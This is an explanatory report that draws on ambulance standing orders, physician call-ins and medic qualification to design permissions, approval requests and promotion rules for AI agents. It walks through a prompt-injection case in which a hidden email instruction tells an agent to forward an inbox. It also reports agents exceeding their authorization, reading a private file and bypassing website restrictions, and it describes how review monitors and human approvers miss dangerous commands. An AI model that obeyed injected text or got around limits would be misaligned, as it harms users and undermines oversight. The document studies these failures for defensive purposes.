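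Crews also have to improvise where a protocol has gaps, and some gaps are deliberate. A fire department representative asked SCEMSA, the ambulance agency for Sacramento County, California, for help defining when crews may restrain a patient. SCEMSA declined to give an absolute definition and replied that no policy could cover every situation. A trained crew can work with that answer, but a program needs a default for cases its rules do not cover.

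### Turning an order into conditions

Suppose the Rangers had an electronic drug case that released epinephrine only when a request satisfied the anaphylaxis order. The medic would enter the patient, the dose and how he planned to give it, and a program would check the request before unlocking the case.

| The order | The program's check | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An approved Ranger medic | The user is on the medical director's list | Someone keeping the list current |
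| 0.3 to 0.5 milligrams | The dose is at least 0.3 and at most 0.5 | Nothing else |
| Into muscle, never a vein | The route entered is "muscle" | The medic then doing so |
| Repeat every five minutes | At least five minutes have passed since this patient's last dose | A record of earlier doses |
| No limit on repeats | The number of doses is below a limit | A physician choosing the limit |
| Systolic pressure below 90 after contact with a known allergen | The latest reading is below 90 and the allergen is in the patient's record | A correct reading and an accurate account of the contact |
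| Sudden hives and trouble breathing | The medic has answered "yes" to both | The medic's judgment |

Amounts, times and counts are easy to translate into rules for a program, and so is the recipient if someone keeps a reliable list. But the program also needs a limit on the number of injections, which the physicians left out. A medic who had given several injections without effect would suspect that something else was wrong, and the handbook tells him to secure the airway early if the patient does not respond. A program with no limit would approve another dose every five minutes for as long as someone asked. The same order limits albuterol, an inhaled drug for wheezing, to three repeats.

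Some clauses with exact thresholds still depend on judgment. San Diego County EMS's *Pain Management* (2025) allows crews to give ketamine under a standing order for pain scores of five or more. The patient must be at least 15 years old, not be pregnant, have no known or suspected intoxication, and score 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates alertness from 3 to 15. Crews score it by observing the patient's eyes, speech and movement. A program can check that the crew entered 15, but not whether that score is correct.

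The intoxication clause also requires judgment, but it makes a mistake less dangerous. Suspicion alone excludes the patient from the standing order, so a crew that is unsure has to call. People who write rules for agents can word judgment clauses the same way, so that an agent that is unsure has to request approval.

A standing order might let an AI agent reopen an online shop once the server "appears stable." The order's author could replace those words with a measurement, such as fewer than one failed request in a thousand for ten minutes. A program could check that, but the shop might pass while its payment page was broken. A person could decide whether the server is stable instead, but that would cause a delay. The author could also let the AI model decide and limit the harm from a wrong answer, for example by reopening the shop to a tenth of its customers first.

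A program will also follow mistakes in an order that a person would notice. One clause of the flu direction, which came into force on 1 September 2026, extends a vaccine licensed for people aged 50 and over to patients who are 49 and will turn 50 by 31 March 2026. Nobody can meet that condition, because the date had passed five months before the direction took effect. The date is probably left over from the previous winter. A nurse might guess that the year should be 2027 and ask, but a program would refuse this vaccine to every 49-year-old all season.

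### Policy languages for agents

Computer scientists have designed languages for writing such rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which each rule names a tool, sets conditions on the details of a request, and allows or forbids requests that meet them. The program that enforces the rules checks prohibitions first and blocks any request that no rule covers. After blocking a request, it can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message.

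The researchers designed Progent mainly against *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email, which are to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account (Slack is a workplace chat service). One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. An unprotected agent might obey it and still finish the summary, so the user might notice nothing. Progent blocks the forwarding because no rule allows the agent to send email.

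Writing separate rules for every task would take too long, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and updates them as the agent works. The danger is that the hidden instruction may also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of requests that the current policy P allows, and P′ is the proposed policy, the change takes effect automatically only when

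A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The old policy must already allow every request that the new one allows. Limiting Slack messages to the user's own account passes this test, but adding permission to send email fails it and needs approval. A conventional program compares the two policies by logic, and the language model does not influence the result.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated tasks and attacks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which includes banking, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo needed approval, and in the main tests the researchers approved all of these automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

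The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Some models are better at resisting these attacks on their own, but the rules still helped. With Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% succeeded with it.

Even with Progent, an attacker can persuade a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product from several it is allowed to buy, or influence what the agent writes to its user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and that malicious text may still cause an update to loosen the rules. Approval protects against such an update only if the approver reads it carefully.

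*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language whose rules resemble medical orders more closely. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The agent may also have information about a coworker called Bob, so a rule checks every transfer and requires the user to confirm it if the recipient is not a verified family member. Other responses include stopping the agent, taking a different action and telling the model to reconsider.

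The researchers tried to make one agent write dangerous programs, such as code that copies sensitive files. Of the 422 programs it tried to run, 364 contained the flaw the researchers had asked for, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 91%. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was false.

Another agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out as many as 79% of the dangerous instructions in some categories, such as those that would break something. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. One rule stopped it from pouring water onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet. The results are strong partly because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same dangers they tested.

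Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. For the robot, 96% of the actions that o1's rules flagged were dangerous, but the rules caught only 71% of the dangerous actions. O1's rules prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while the researchers' own rules prevented them in all eight. Newer models may write better rules, but someone should still review a model's draft before it takes effect, as the pharmacist, doctor and midwife did for the flu direction.

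Progent and AgentSpec can express different parts of a medical order. A Progent condition covers only the details of the current request, so it can limit the dose but not the number of doses or the time between them. AgentSpec's checks can use the agent's earlier actions, so they can count doses. Neither language has a built-in field for the approver's name or the rule's expiry date. A company that wants its rules to lapse like a Patient Group Direction has to add these details itself.

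### Enforcing a rule or asking the model to follow it

A company can also tell the model what to do. The instruction "never email customer records to anyone outside the company" takes a minute to write and needs no special language. The model can apply it to cases the author did not foresee, such as a customer's details pasted into a meeting invitation. But the model reads the instruction as text, along with everything else it is given, and may misread it or follow a conflicting instruction hidden in an email.

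The ASB tests included three defenses that relied on wording alone. The first put markers around the user's request and told the model to follow only what was inside them. The second repeated the user's task after each tool result, and the third told the model to ignore all other commands. Shi and colleagues found these defenses ineffective. Models have become more resistant since then, but even a model that nearly always follows an instruction may not follow it the next time.

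A rule outside the model works even if an attacker has completely fooled the model, because the surrounding program checks the request whatever the reasons for it. However, the program can check only requests that pass through it. One way of installing Progent requires no changes to the agent's code but misses any tools built into the agent. An agent blocked from sending email through the official tool might still send it with a program it wrote, if nothing checks that program.

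When Progent blocks a request, it returns a standard error message with instructions to try other tools or details and continue the task. This helps when an attack has distracted the agent, but it could also encourage the agent to look for a way around a legitimate limit. A company following the medical model would have the program notify a supervisor when a request falls outside the order.

Most orders will need both instructions for the model and rules outside it. An agent that locks accounts after suspicious logins needs instructions describing what a suspicious login looks like, because no short list of conditions will cover every case. The limit on how many accounts it may lock in an hour should be a rule outside the model, so that the limit still holds if the agent misunderstands its instructions or someone tricks it.

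## When to stop and call the supervisor

Standing orders cannot cover every case, so crews sometimes have to ask a physician what to do, which takes time the patient may not have. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Qualifications, Responsibilities, and Authority of Individuals and Institutions* (2022), a voluntary standard for supervising ambulance crews, therefore requires local protocols to define when crews must contact a physician.

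### Treat first or call first

Ambulance protocols combine three arrangements:

- The crew acts and reports later. The flight paramedic who gave the soldier 7 milligrams of ketamine phoned nobody, and a physician would learn of the dose from the record.
- The crew acts while calling. A Ranger medic who recognizes anaphylaxis injects epinephrine immediately and contacts a physician as soon as feasible. The first dose is urgent, but the patient may soon need more than the order covers.
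- The crew calls before acting. Massachusetts paramedics need a physician's order before they stop trying to revive a patient whose heart has stopped.

Calling first makes sense when a decision is irreversible but can wait a few minutes. Paramedics deciding whether to stop resuscitation lose little by continuing chest compressions during the call, but a patient with anaphylaxis could die if treatment had to wait for one.

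Some triggers for a call are fixed, and others depend on the crew's judgment. *Retrospective Analysis of Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Physician Medical Control Calls* (Rai, Tennyson and Marshall, 2020) describes both kinds at a Massachusetts ambulance system. Crews there can usually accept a patient's refusal to go to the hospital on their own, but they must call if they have already given invasive treatment. The system also encourages them to call when they doubt the patient is capable of making that decision.

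### A call from start to finish

Suppose a crew in that system finds a diabetic man unconscious with very low blood sugar. A paramedic gives him dextrose, a form of sugar, through a vein. He wakes within minutes and refuses to go to the hospital. The call might go like this:

1. Trigger: the man has refused transport after invasive treatment, so the paramedic has to call even though he now seems well.
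2. Report: the paramedic gives her name and license level and explains that she is calling about a refusal. She then gives the patient's age, what the crew found, what they gave him and how he is now. Starting with the reason for the call helps the physician know which details matter.
3. Order: the physician asks what medicines the man takes and learns that one of them can lower his blood sugar again hours later. She speaks to him, but he still refuses. She orders 15 grams of glucose gel by mouth and another blood sugar test in 15 minutes.
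4. Read-back: the paramedic repeats the drug, the amount, how to give it and when to test again, and the physician confirms. This catches mistakes such as hearing "fifteen" as "fifty."
5. Record: the paramedic writes down the physician's name, the order, the time and the result. Massachusetts also requires an audio recording of the call.

Physicians also need practice at answering calls from EMS crews. *Online Medical Control for EMS* (Tift and Nable, 2020) reports that their training for this varies widely, and offers a course with practice calls over two-way radios.

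If an order seems wrong, the paramedic should say so during the read-back and mention any fact the physician may have missed, such as an allergy. If the physician insists on something the paramedic believes is dangerous, the paramedic should decline, continue the care her standing orders allow and ask for another physician. She should also decline any order outside her scope of practice, because a physician cannot widen that scope by radio or by signing a form.

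Sometimes the patient's own doctor is at the scene and wants treatment that differs from the protocol. ASTM tells the crew to put that doctor in touch with the physician on the radio, so the crew does not have to settle a dispute between two physicians. An agent that receives conflicting instructions from two managers could likewise ask them to resolve the conflict and wait.

An agent's request for approval can follow the same steps as the paramedic's call. It should first state the proposed action, then explain why the order does not cover it, what the agent has already done and the consequences of waiting. Software can enforce the read-back more strictly than people can. If a supervisor approves a payment of $640 to a named supplier, the program running the agent can store those details and refuse to run any other payment under that approval.

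### What calls change and how long they take

Older studies suggest that physicians on the radio seldom changed what crews did. In *On-line Medical Direction* (1995), Wuerz, Swope and colleagues had observers follow 245 cases at a university hospital. Physicians gave orders in 47 of them (19%), and many were for treatments that the crews' standing orders already allowed. In *On-line medical command in theory and practice* (1989), Erder, Davidson and Cheney studied a system that required calls for a broad range of patients. Only 3.7% of the calls led a physician to depart from the written protocol.

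Crews in the same system spent an average of eight minutes longer on scene when they called. Erder and colleagues also found that 5.5% of patients improved before reaching the hospital when the crew had called, compared with 3.2% when it had not. The calls may have helped, but the two groups of patients may also have already differed in how ill they were.

*On-line medical control versus protocol-based prehospital care* (Rottman, Schriger and Charlop, 1997) is a before-and-after study of paramedics who stopped calling a radio base about three common complaints and followed written protocols instead. Specially certified nurses at the base had previously given them instructions. After the switch, the paramedics' time on scene and choice of treatment both improved slightly, though other changes during the same period could have contributed.

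As standing orders have come to cover routine cases, calls to physicians have become rarer and harder. Rai and colleagues listened to all 519 calls made to their physicians' dedicated line in 2016, which lasted about three minutes on average. The ambulance services they supervised answered more than 120,000 calls a year, and the researchers estimate that crews sought a physician's advice in under 1% of responses. Crews could also radio the destination hospital, but the recordings do not include those conversations.

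The most common reason for calling was a patient's refusal, in 167 cases. The physician spoke directly to 48 of these patients and changed the minds of five. Another 12% of calls were about what level of ambulance crew a patient needed for a transfer between hospitals. Both kinds of call depend on judgment or knowledge of the wider system, which a treatment protocol cannot easily supply.

Video gives the physician more information but can take longer. *Video support for prehospital stroke consultation* found that video consultation raised the median time on scene in simulated strokes from 16 minutes to 22. Only four crews tried it, and none had used video before.

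*Telemedical support for prehospital emergency medical service in severe emergencies* (Kowark, Felzen and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest trial, which took place in Aachen, Germany, in 2018 and 2019. Researchers randomly assigned 3,531 emergencies either to paramedics who could consult a physician by video or to paramedics with a physician traveling separately to the scene. An independent committee looked for harmful events, such as a drop in blood pressure, that the choice of service might have caused. It found one among 1,544 patients in the video group and none among 1,676 in the other group.

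Paramedics in the video group decided they needed no physician in 58% of cases. When a physician was already on the way, they canceled the visit in only 6% of cases. Many physician visits may therefore have been unnecessary. The trial excluded patients with immediately life-threatening conditions, who might need hands-on treatment from a physician as well as advice.

Records were more complete when remote physicians were involved. For example, they listed allergies for 89% of patients, compared with 61% for physicians at the scene. The remote physicians had checklists on their screens, but they were also more experienced, so we can't tell from the trial how much the checklists helped. Even so, an approval screen for an agent could list the facts a supervisor should check before deciding.

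### Losing contact and holding a patient

A crew that loses radio contact can still follow its standing orders, but it gains no extra authority. In Aachen, German law required paramedics to consult the remote physician before giving drugs. If they could not reach that physician, another physician had to come in person.

Some American ambulance systems write a separate order for communication failure, which lets crews give certain treatments that normally require a call and report them afterward. This helps patients who need one of those treatments and would not survive the wait, but the physician has to choose the treatments beforehand.

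Soldiers may lose contact for longer, and evacuation may be impossible. The 75th Ranger Regiment expects a platoon medic to care for trauma patients for less than four hours. A resuscitation team, with a senior medic and a more highly trained provider, can care for two critically ill patients for up to six hours. If no aircraft can come, a medic may have to keep someone alive for a day or more, doing work that intensive care staff would do in a hospital.

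U.S. military medics can get help by phone from ADVISOR, a service that connects them to specialists around the clock. Before calling, the medic writes down the injuries, the treatment so far and how the patient's vital signs have changed. The notes should also list the remaining drugs and equipment, so that the specialist does not recommend something the medic lacks. The medic can also send photographs if the connection allows.

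The specialist should leave the medic with instructions for the hours ahead as well as for the current problem. They might specify which drug to give if the patient's blood pressure falls below a certain level, and when to call again. These are in effect standing orders for one patient, which the medic can follow if the connection fails. An engineer leaving an agent to work overnight could prepare it the same way, by going through the likely problems and deciding what it should do about each.

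### Fixed triggers and the agent's own doubt

Software can enforce a fixed trigger, such as holding every payment above $500, without relying on the agent to notice anything. But a fixed trigger stops many actions that the user wanted. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a simulated day of 18 actions by a personal assistant agent. Thirteen involved spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something or reading private information. Seven of the 18 went beyond the user's goals. A rule that held all 13 for approval would therefore hold at least six actions that the user's goals required.

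The alternative is to let the agent ask when it is unsure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude Code also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

Most of these stops were to get information or a preference from the user. Claude offered a choice of approaches in 35% of them and asked for approval or confirmation before acting in only 11%. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Asking more often on hard tasks shows some awareness of uncertainty, but an agent can be sure how to do something it isn't permitted to do.

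*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports that agents carrying out tasks for a user went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs. One agent, for instance, searched outside its assigned folder and read a private finance file. In paired tests, agents overstepped about as often when this directly harmed safety or privacy as when it did not, so whether an agent stopped was a poor guide to how dangerous the action was.

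Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes similar behavior on real websites, including some run by U.S. government agencies. Anthropic groups the unintended actions into four categories, and in two of them Claude got around a restriction, such as a fee for access to data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

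A medic who finds a drug cabinet locked knows to ask for the key. An agent that is denied access may treat the denial as a technical problem to solve, so telling it to ask when unsure may not be enough. Its operator should also require it to call the supervisor whenever it is refused access. The agent can then make further calls when it is unsure in situations that nobody foresaw.

### Too few calls and too many

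An agent that calls too rarely takes actions its supervisor would have refused, but calling too often teaches the supervisor to approve without reading (*approval fatigue*). *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users described, including some on Reddit, and counts 276 cases of agents taking consequential steps without asking and 81 of agents asking needlessly. These figures may undercount needless requests, because people are probably more likely to complain about a deleted file than an extra question.

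Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. That can work for programming, where tests often reveal a mistake before the code is released, but it would not help with an email the agent has already sent.

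Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless. To find out how closely people read the requests, Anthropic had a research company replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

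The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. People did much better in a browser game described in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026), where players made 409,000 decisions and missed about a third of the threats. But the players knew they were looking for threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. In ordinary work, threats are rare and people get no warning that one is coming.

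Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison between asking about everything and asking about less. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous commands. If it asks about every command, tired reviewers catch about 5 of the dangerous ones. If it asks only about commands on a short list, reviewers might stay as alert as they were early in the session. Let *s* be the share of dangerous commands that the list includes. The reviewers then catch 100 × *s* × 0.17 of them, which is more than 5 whenever

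*s* > 0.05 / 0.17 ≈ 0.29

The short list could therefore miss two-thirds of the dangerous commands and still protect the user better than asking about everything, assuming that alertness depends only on the number of earlier requests. But even a perfect list would catch only 17 of the 100, so reducing the number of requests is not enough.

It may also help for the agent to ask about larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many of those rejections may reflect taste instead of danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. A supervisor could approve a plan once, let the agent carry out the routine steps, and require a separate request for anything irreversible. Such requests could be rare, since only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions.

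Anthropic's auto mode instead gives most of the reviewing to another AI model, which checks riskier actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. The model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But he points out that 11% of the commands would still have gone through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

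Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a harder test on 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user permitted. The reviewing model missed 17% of them. In most of these misses, it identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier remark by the user as permission. Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions when changes could seriously damage a live system.

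When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent to look for a safer way to do the task without working around the restriction. It turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A company following the medical model would call a person after the first block if the action were serious. This wouldn't necessarily cause many interruptions, because an early version of the reviewing model wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session of 500 harmless actions would produce about two false alarms.

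Supervisors can also lose the knowledge they need to judge a request. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of automation weakens critical thinking, and that developers should design agents to support the people overseeing them. A supervisor who no longer does the work may miss a mistake in a request even after reading it carefully.

An operator can count how often an agent asks its supervisor, as Utah's prescribing pilots do, but needs to review a sample of the actions it took without asking to learn when it should have asked.

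### When the supervisor does not answer

An agent should never treat silence as approval. If nobody answers, it should hold the action, try a second person through another channel, and continue with any other work it is allowed to do. When Claude Code runs in auto mode with no user available, it ends the run once it reaches the limit on blocked actions. Stopping is usually safe in programming, because the files stay as they were and someone can resume the work later.

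In other work, stopping can do harm. The person who writes the order should decide beforehand what the agent will do in each of these situations:

| When nobody answers | Default |
|---|---|
| Waiting does little harm | Hold the action and keep trying to reach someone |
| Waiting does increasing harm, and a reversible step would limit it | Take that step if the order lists it, then report |
| Only an irreversible step would help | Hold, unless the order names the step and the conditions for taking it |
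| The agent is partway through a task that is unsafe to leave unfinished | Return to the last safe point, or finish if the order allows it |

Suppose the cooling fails at 3 a.m. in a server room that an agent looks after. The order could tell it to phone two engineers and wait five minutes. If neither answers, the agent could shut down the test machines, which nobody needs overnight. If the temperature kept rising past a stated limit, it could shut down the rest in a set sequence. The company would lose some sales, but overheating could destroy the machines and the data on them.

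Such an order gives an attacker a reason to block the agent's messages, because the agent can do more when nobody answers. The order should include only actions the company could accept even if someone had caused the silence deliberately. The surrounding program, not the agent, should confirm that the calls went out and that the full five minutes passed.

An agent should get any approval it needs before starting a task that is unsafe to leave half finished. For example, moving a shop's customer records to a new database might take four hours, and the shop cannot open until the move is complete. If the agent starts at midnight and needs permission at 2 a.m., everyone may be asleep, so its supervisor should decide before going to bed whether the agent may finish the move or must restore the old database.

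## Widening what a medic or an agent may do

A supervisor who has approved the same kind of request a hundred times may decide that the agent no longer needs to ask. Medicine makes that decision about medics in five steps. A medic takes a course, passes an exam, practices under supervision, gets a local physician's approval, and periodically retakes tests to keep that approval. The exam shows that the medic could do something once, often on a training model, but only supervised practice shows what the medic does with real patients.

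### How a Ranger medic qualifies

Every Ranger medic goes through Ranger Medic Assessment and Validation once a year, in the 90 days before deploying. In 2022 it took 76 hours, 48 of them practical.

After a period of study, the medic takes a written exam. He needs 70% to pass, and must also correctly answer any questions the regiment designates as mandatory. He then performs procedures on training models without prompting, and treats simulated casualties in full gear, with smoke and poor light. The number of casualties grows until he has to manage many at once. Graders check results as well as technique. For an intravenous line, they check that it is in the right place, that fluid flows through it and that it stays in.

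Finally, the medic goes before a board that includes the battalion's physician, its physician assistant and experienced medics. They can ask about any part of the material, his past conduct and any weaknesses that showed up earlier. The board then chooses one of three results:

| Result | Main requirements | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fully mission qualified | Average above 90%, no task below 80%, and at least one complete training cycle | May deploy with minimal medical supervision |
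| Basic mission qualified | Average above 80%, no task below 70% | May not serve as a company's senior medic |
| Not qualified | Below 70% on the exam or a critical task, lapsed certificates, or a violation of medical practice | Leaves his unit and retrains until he passes |

A medic who averages 95% but scores 75% on emergency airways gets only the basic result. An agent likewise needs a minimum score for each task, because a high average could hide one dangerous weakness among many easy successes. Full qualification also requires completing a training cycle, so no exam score is enough on its own.

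The medic's scope of practice covers only the coming deployment. More senior positions bring more independence. According to the 75th Ranger Regiment, a platoon medic treats basic conditions independently but needs oversight or medical direction for difficult ones. A company senior medic on deployment independently provides some care that a physician assistant or similar professional would normally give. He also trains and validates the platoon medics, which gives him a say in their promotion.

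### Residency and trust in one task at a time

Doctors who have finished medical school train in a specialty as *residents*, treating patients under experienced physicians. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits American residency programs. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) including FAQs* (2026) defines three levels of supervision:

- Direct supervision: the supervising physician is with the resident for the key parts of the visit, or watches by live video where the specialty allows it.
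- Indirect supervision: the physician is not watching but is immediately available to give advice or take over direct supervision.
- Oversight: the physician reviews the care afterward and gives feedback.

New residents must start under direct supervision. The residency program's director and faculty then use specific criteria to decide how much authority to give each resident, and they must define when a resident has to contact a supervisor. Supervision can tighten again, even for a procedure the resident has done many times, if the patient is unusually ill or the case is complex. A company could similarly vary an agent's permissions, letting it restart a software program unsupervised on a quiet night but not during the busiest hour of a sale.

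A resident's year of training is a poor guide to which tasks that resident can do alone. Medical educators therefore often grant trust for one *entrustable professional activity* at a time, a unit of work that a supervisor can hand over as a whole. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* distinguishes these activities from competencies, which are qualities of a person. For example, explaining a test result to a patient and agreeing on the next step is an activity that requires competencies such as medical knowledge and clear communication.

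The most common scale for these decisions has five levels:

1. The trainee watches but does not do the task.
2. The trainee does it with a supervisor present and actively involved.
3. The trainee does it with a supervisor close by, who comes when asked.
4. The trainee does it with a supervisor at a distance, or one who reviews it afterward.
5. The trainee supervises more junior people doing it.

Taiwan's version for technologists who operate medical imaging equipment divides indirect supervision further. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* describes three stages, in which the supervisor checks every item, then only key items, and then key items only if needed. A company could relax its review of an agent in the same order. It might check every field of a customer record that the agent changes, then only the bank details, and then the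 bank details only when the agent or a program flags a possible problem.

The written description of an activity can also work as a template for an agent's permission. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* describes an occupational therapy task in eight parts, including the limits of the task, the risks if the trainee fails, the evidence a supervisor should use in deciding whether to entrust the task, the level of supervision to reach by each stage of training, and an expiration date.

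### How reliable supervisors' decisions are

A supervisor might leave a trainee alone because the trainee is good, because the case is simple, or because there is an emergency elsewhere. *A collective case study of supervision and competence judgments* explains that some rating scales record what the supervisor did, from taking over the procedure to not needing to be there, while others rate what the trainee could do in future. Both kinds measure supervision but also imply a judgment of competence, and researchers still know little about how supervision and competence judgments affect each other.

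Simple precautions can exclude some worthless ratings. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance*, supervisors rated medical students on a five-level trust scale. They first had to say whether they had directly observed the student caring for patients and whether they felt comfortable making the decision. They could also choose "unable to evaluate." The ratings did not affect grades, so supervisors had less reason to be generous. A company could ask its reviewers similar questions and exclude approvals by people who had only glanced at the agent's work.

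Combining several ratings also helps. Let *r* be the reliability of one rating, meaning the share of the variation between ratings that reflects real differences between trainees. A standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *n* independent ratings:

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If one rating had a reliability (*r*) of 0.3, it would be mostly noise, but the average of ten would have a reliability of 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81. Ten ratings from the same supervisor would be less informative, because that supervisor's habits would affect all of them.

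American residency programs already spread the judgment among several people. A revision proposed in September 2026, ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency) Tracked Changes Copy* (2026), calls for assessments from a mix of people, such as faculty, peers and patients. A committee with at least three faculty members would review the assessments at least every six months. The program director would remain responsible for the final decision, and each resident would have a yearly assessment of readiness to move up.

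A correct decision to let a medic do more can become out of date as the medic's skills fade. Concern about this led the U.S. Army to develop a test in 2002 for combat medics to take every six months, according to *Evaluation of the Combat Medic Skills Validation Test*. The Rangers test yearly, and professional guidance for American ambulance services recommends rechecking crews at least every two years. No single interval can suit every skill. Cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) technique usually worsens within months of a course, but a paramedic who starts intravenous lines on every shift gets constant practice. Emergency airway procedures are particularly worrying because most medics rarely perform them.

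### Two schemes for promoting agents

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a scheme in which an agent gains autonomy in one skill at a time. An agent might schedule meetings on its own while a person still approves every contract it drafts. Each skill moves through four stages:

- Observe-only: the agent learns from records of a professional's work and produces no output.
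- Sandbox: the agent writes drafts, and a supervisor reviews all of them before they take effect.
- Draft: the agent prepares work for use, and a person approves it before it has any effect outside the system.
- Autonomous: the agent acts alone under continuous monitoring, and a person steps in only for exceptions.

A person's authorization is enough to move a skill from observation to the sandbox. Later promotions also require evidence from the agent's *correction rate*, the share of its outputs that a person had to correct. The program calculates this rate for successive batches of outputs, without overlap. If ρₜ is the rate in the latest batch, the rule is:

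promote ⇔ (ρₜ < ρₜ₋₃) and (ρₜ ≤ τ) and Q and H

The first condition requires a lower correction rate than three batches earlier. The second requires a rate no higher than a limit, τ. Q requires enough of the outputs to reach a minimum quality score, and it applies only if the company has a validated way of scoring them. H requires a person to explicitly authorize the promotion. The program moves a skill down without needing authorization when corrections become too frequent or the work becomes too unfamiliar.

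For example, a company might use batches of 100 replies to customers and accept a correction rate of up to 5%. If people correct 12 replies in the first batch, then 9, 6 and 3, the agent meets the first two conditions after the fourth batch.

An agent that needed no corrections three batches ago cannot meet the improvement condition now, because its rate cannot fall below zero, so a perfect agent would never qualify. An agent whose true rate stayed at 4% would pass the comparison by luck nearly half the time. It would be simpler to drop the condition once the correction rate has stayed under the limit for several batches.

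A low correction rate may also mean that the reviewer has stopped reading. If *e* is the share of outputs with mistakes and *d* is the share of those mistakes that the reviewer catches, then

correction rate = e × d

An agent that gets 20% of its work wrong will seem to meet a 5% limit if its reviewer catches only a quarter of the mistakes. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic checks with planted errors, which let a company estimate *d*, the share of errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer finds 6 of 20 planted errors, *d* is about 0.3, and a measured correction rate of 5% suggests a true error rate of about 17%.

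A small pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition. One language model gave advice in the style of a particular professional, and another scored it from 0 to 1 on six qualities. Material prepared with the professional raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. The score fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to a new topic, and a change of method restored it. The pilot tested ways of improving the agent's advice but did not put any agent through the promotion rule, so nobody yet knows whether the rule promotes the right agents.

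Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose three levels for medical AI. At Level 1 the system only notices problems and alerts people. At Level 2 it makes recommendations, which a person can review before anyone acts on them. At Level 3 it takes a limited direct part in specific tasks, still under supervision. The conditions for promotion are "sufficient confirmation of reliability" for Level 2 and convincing evidence of safe, stable behavior for Level 3. As formulas, they would be:

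Level 1 → Level 2 ⇔ reliability ≥ a

Level 2 → Level 3 ⇔ safety and stability ≥ b

The proposal gives no values for *a* and *b*, so a hospital eager to promote a system could treat almost any evidence as sufficient. It does suggest measures, including how often reviewers change the system's output, how often its actions stay within its authority, and how much these figures vary over time. A hospital could turn these into a rule, such as promoting a system after three months in which physicians changed fewer than 2% of its recommendations and it never exceeded its authority. Zabolotnii and colleagues offer their measures as a starting point for research and have not tested the scheme.

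Experience with the highest levels is also scarce. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), Zhu, Tian and colleagues reviewed more than 300 studies, mostly about medical imaging. They concluded that no current system fully reached the level at which an agent runs a whole clinical workflow with minimal oversight.

### How many good cases are enough

Suppose reviewers check 250 of an agent's cases and find no serious errors. If its true rate of serious errors is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁵⁰. The usual upper limit, with 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

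(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.012

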